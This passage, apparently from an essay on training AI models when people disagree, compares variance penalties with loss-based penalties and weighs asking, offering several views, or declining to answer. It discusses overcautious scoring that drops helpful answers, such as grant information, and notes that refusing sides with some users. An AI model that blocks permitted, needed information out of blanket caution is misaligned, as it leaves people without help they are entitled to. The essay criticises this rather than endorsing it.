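Suppose half of users prefer blunt advice and half prefer gentle advice. Each kind is worth 9 to the users who prefer it and 3 to the others, so each has an average value of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. A bland answer is worth 5 to everyone. If the developer subtracts half the standard deviation from each average, the blunt and gentle answers fall to 4.5 and the bland answer scores highest, although nobody likes it best.

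The effect on minorities depends on whether they gain or lose from the contested answer. In the table, leaving the answer out is worth 0 to everyone. The first row covers the college chatbot discussed earlier, and the second covers a joke that most people enjoy and a few find deeply hurtful.

| Contested answer | Value to different people | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus half the standard deviation |
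|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the Pell Grant | 10 for 20%, −1 for 80% | 1.2 | 4.4 | −1.0 |
| Tell the joke | 2 for 90%, −10 for 10% | 0.8 | 3.6 | −1.0 |

The penalty removes both the joke and the grant. This protects the people whom the joke would hurt, but it also deprives low-income students of information they need, because a standard deviation treats large gains like large losses. A penalty based only on losses can separate the two cases. If the developer uses the midpoint between the average and the worst tenth as the score, the grant remains with a score of 0.1, and only the joke, at −4.6, is removed.

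Defenders of the penalty can reply that caution is right when the subject is dangerous. If four annotators like an answer about medicine and a pharmacist rejects it, their disagreement may be the only sign that the answer gives a lethal dose. A dull answer does little harm by comparison. Some evidence supports this argument. The cautious scoring that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested roughly halved the share of pairs in which the unsafe answer scored higher, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

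This reply justifies a penalty in dangerous domains, but annotators disagree about style far more often than about safety, so a uniform penalty on disagreement would mostly suppress differences in style. It makes more sense to penalise uncertainty from too little data in every domain, and to penalise disagreement only where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### Asking, offering several views, or declining

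A developer can also leave the choice open until a user asks a question. The assistant might then ask what the user wants, present several views, or decline to answer.

Asking works best when the user knows something that the model doesn't, such as which kind of mole they mean or whether they want blunt advice. Suppose a share m of users want the most popular answer, the wrong answer costs a user L, and a question costs everyone c. Asking is worthwhile if

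$$c<(1-m)L$$

When users split 60–40 between two answers, asking which one a user prefers is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than 40% of the harm from a wrong answer. With a 95–5 split, the limit is 5%. Constant questions about tone would soon annoy people, so a good assistant should ask only when users are closely divided or the choice matters a great deal, and it should remember the reply.

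The participants in PRISM-X seemed comfortable with systems that learn from their stated wishes. But when one response in the WildBench test asked for clarification, the AI judge usually preferred the other, and a developer who trains on these judgments will teach the assistant to guess. Asking the user also doesn't make up for knowledge the model lacks. If the model doesn't know the safe dose of a drug, the user probably doesn't either.

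Presenting several views suits questions where people disagree and the user may want to see the alternatives, such as how to reduce income inequality. Models don't produce a good range of views by default, and in tests by Zhang, Milli and colleagues they often failed to even when asked for diverse values.

It is less clear whether users are better off with such answers. The answers are longer, and people in PRISM-X tended to choose longer answers, so a preference for them would be weak evidence that the range of views helped. They can also be tactless, since someone in mourning may not want a survey of religious and secular ways to grieve.

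Declining to answer makes sense when the model lacks knowledge and a mistake would be serious, especially if the assistant can refer the user to an expert. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes that a system abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold or is large relative to the estimated value. But the paper's main results don't report how often the agent abstained or whether abstaining helped.

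If people disagree about whether the assistant should answer at all, then by refusing it also sides with those who would rather it didn't.
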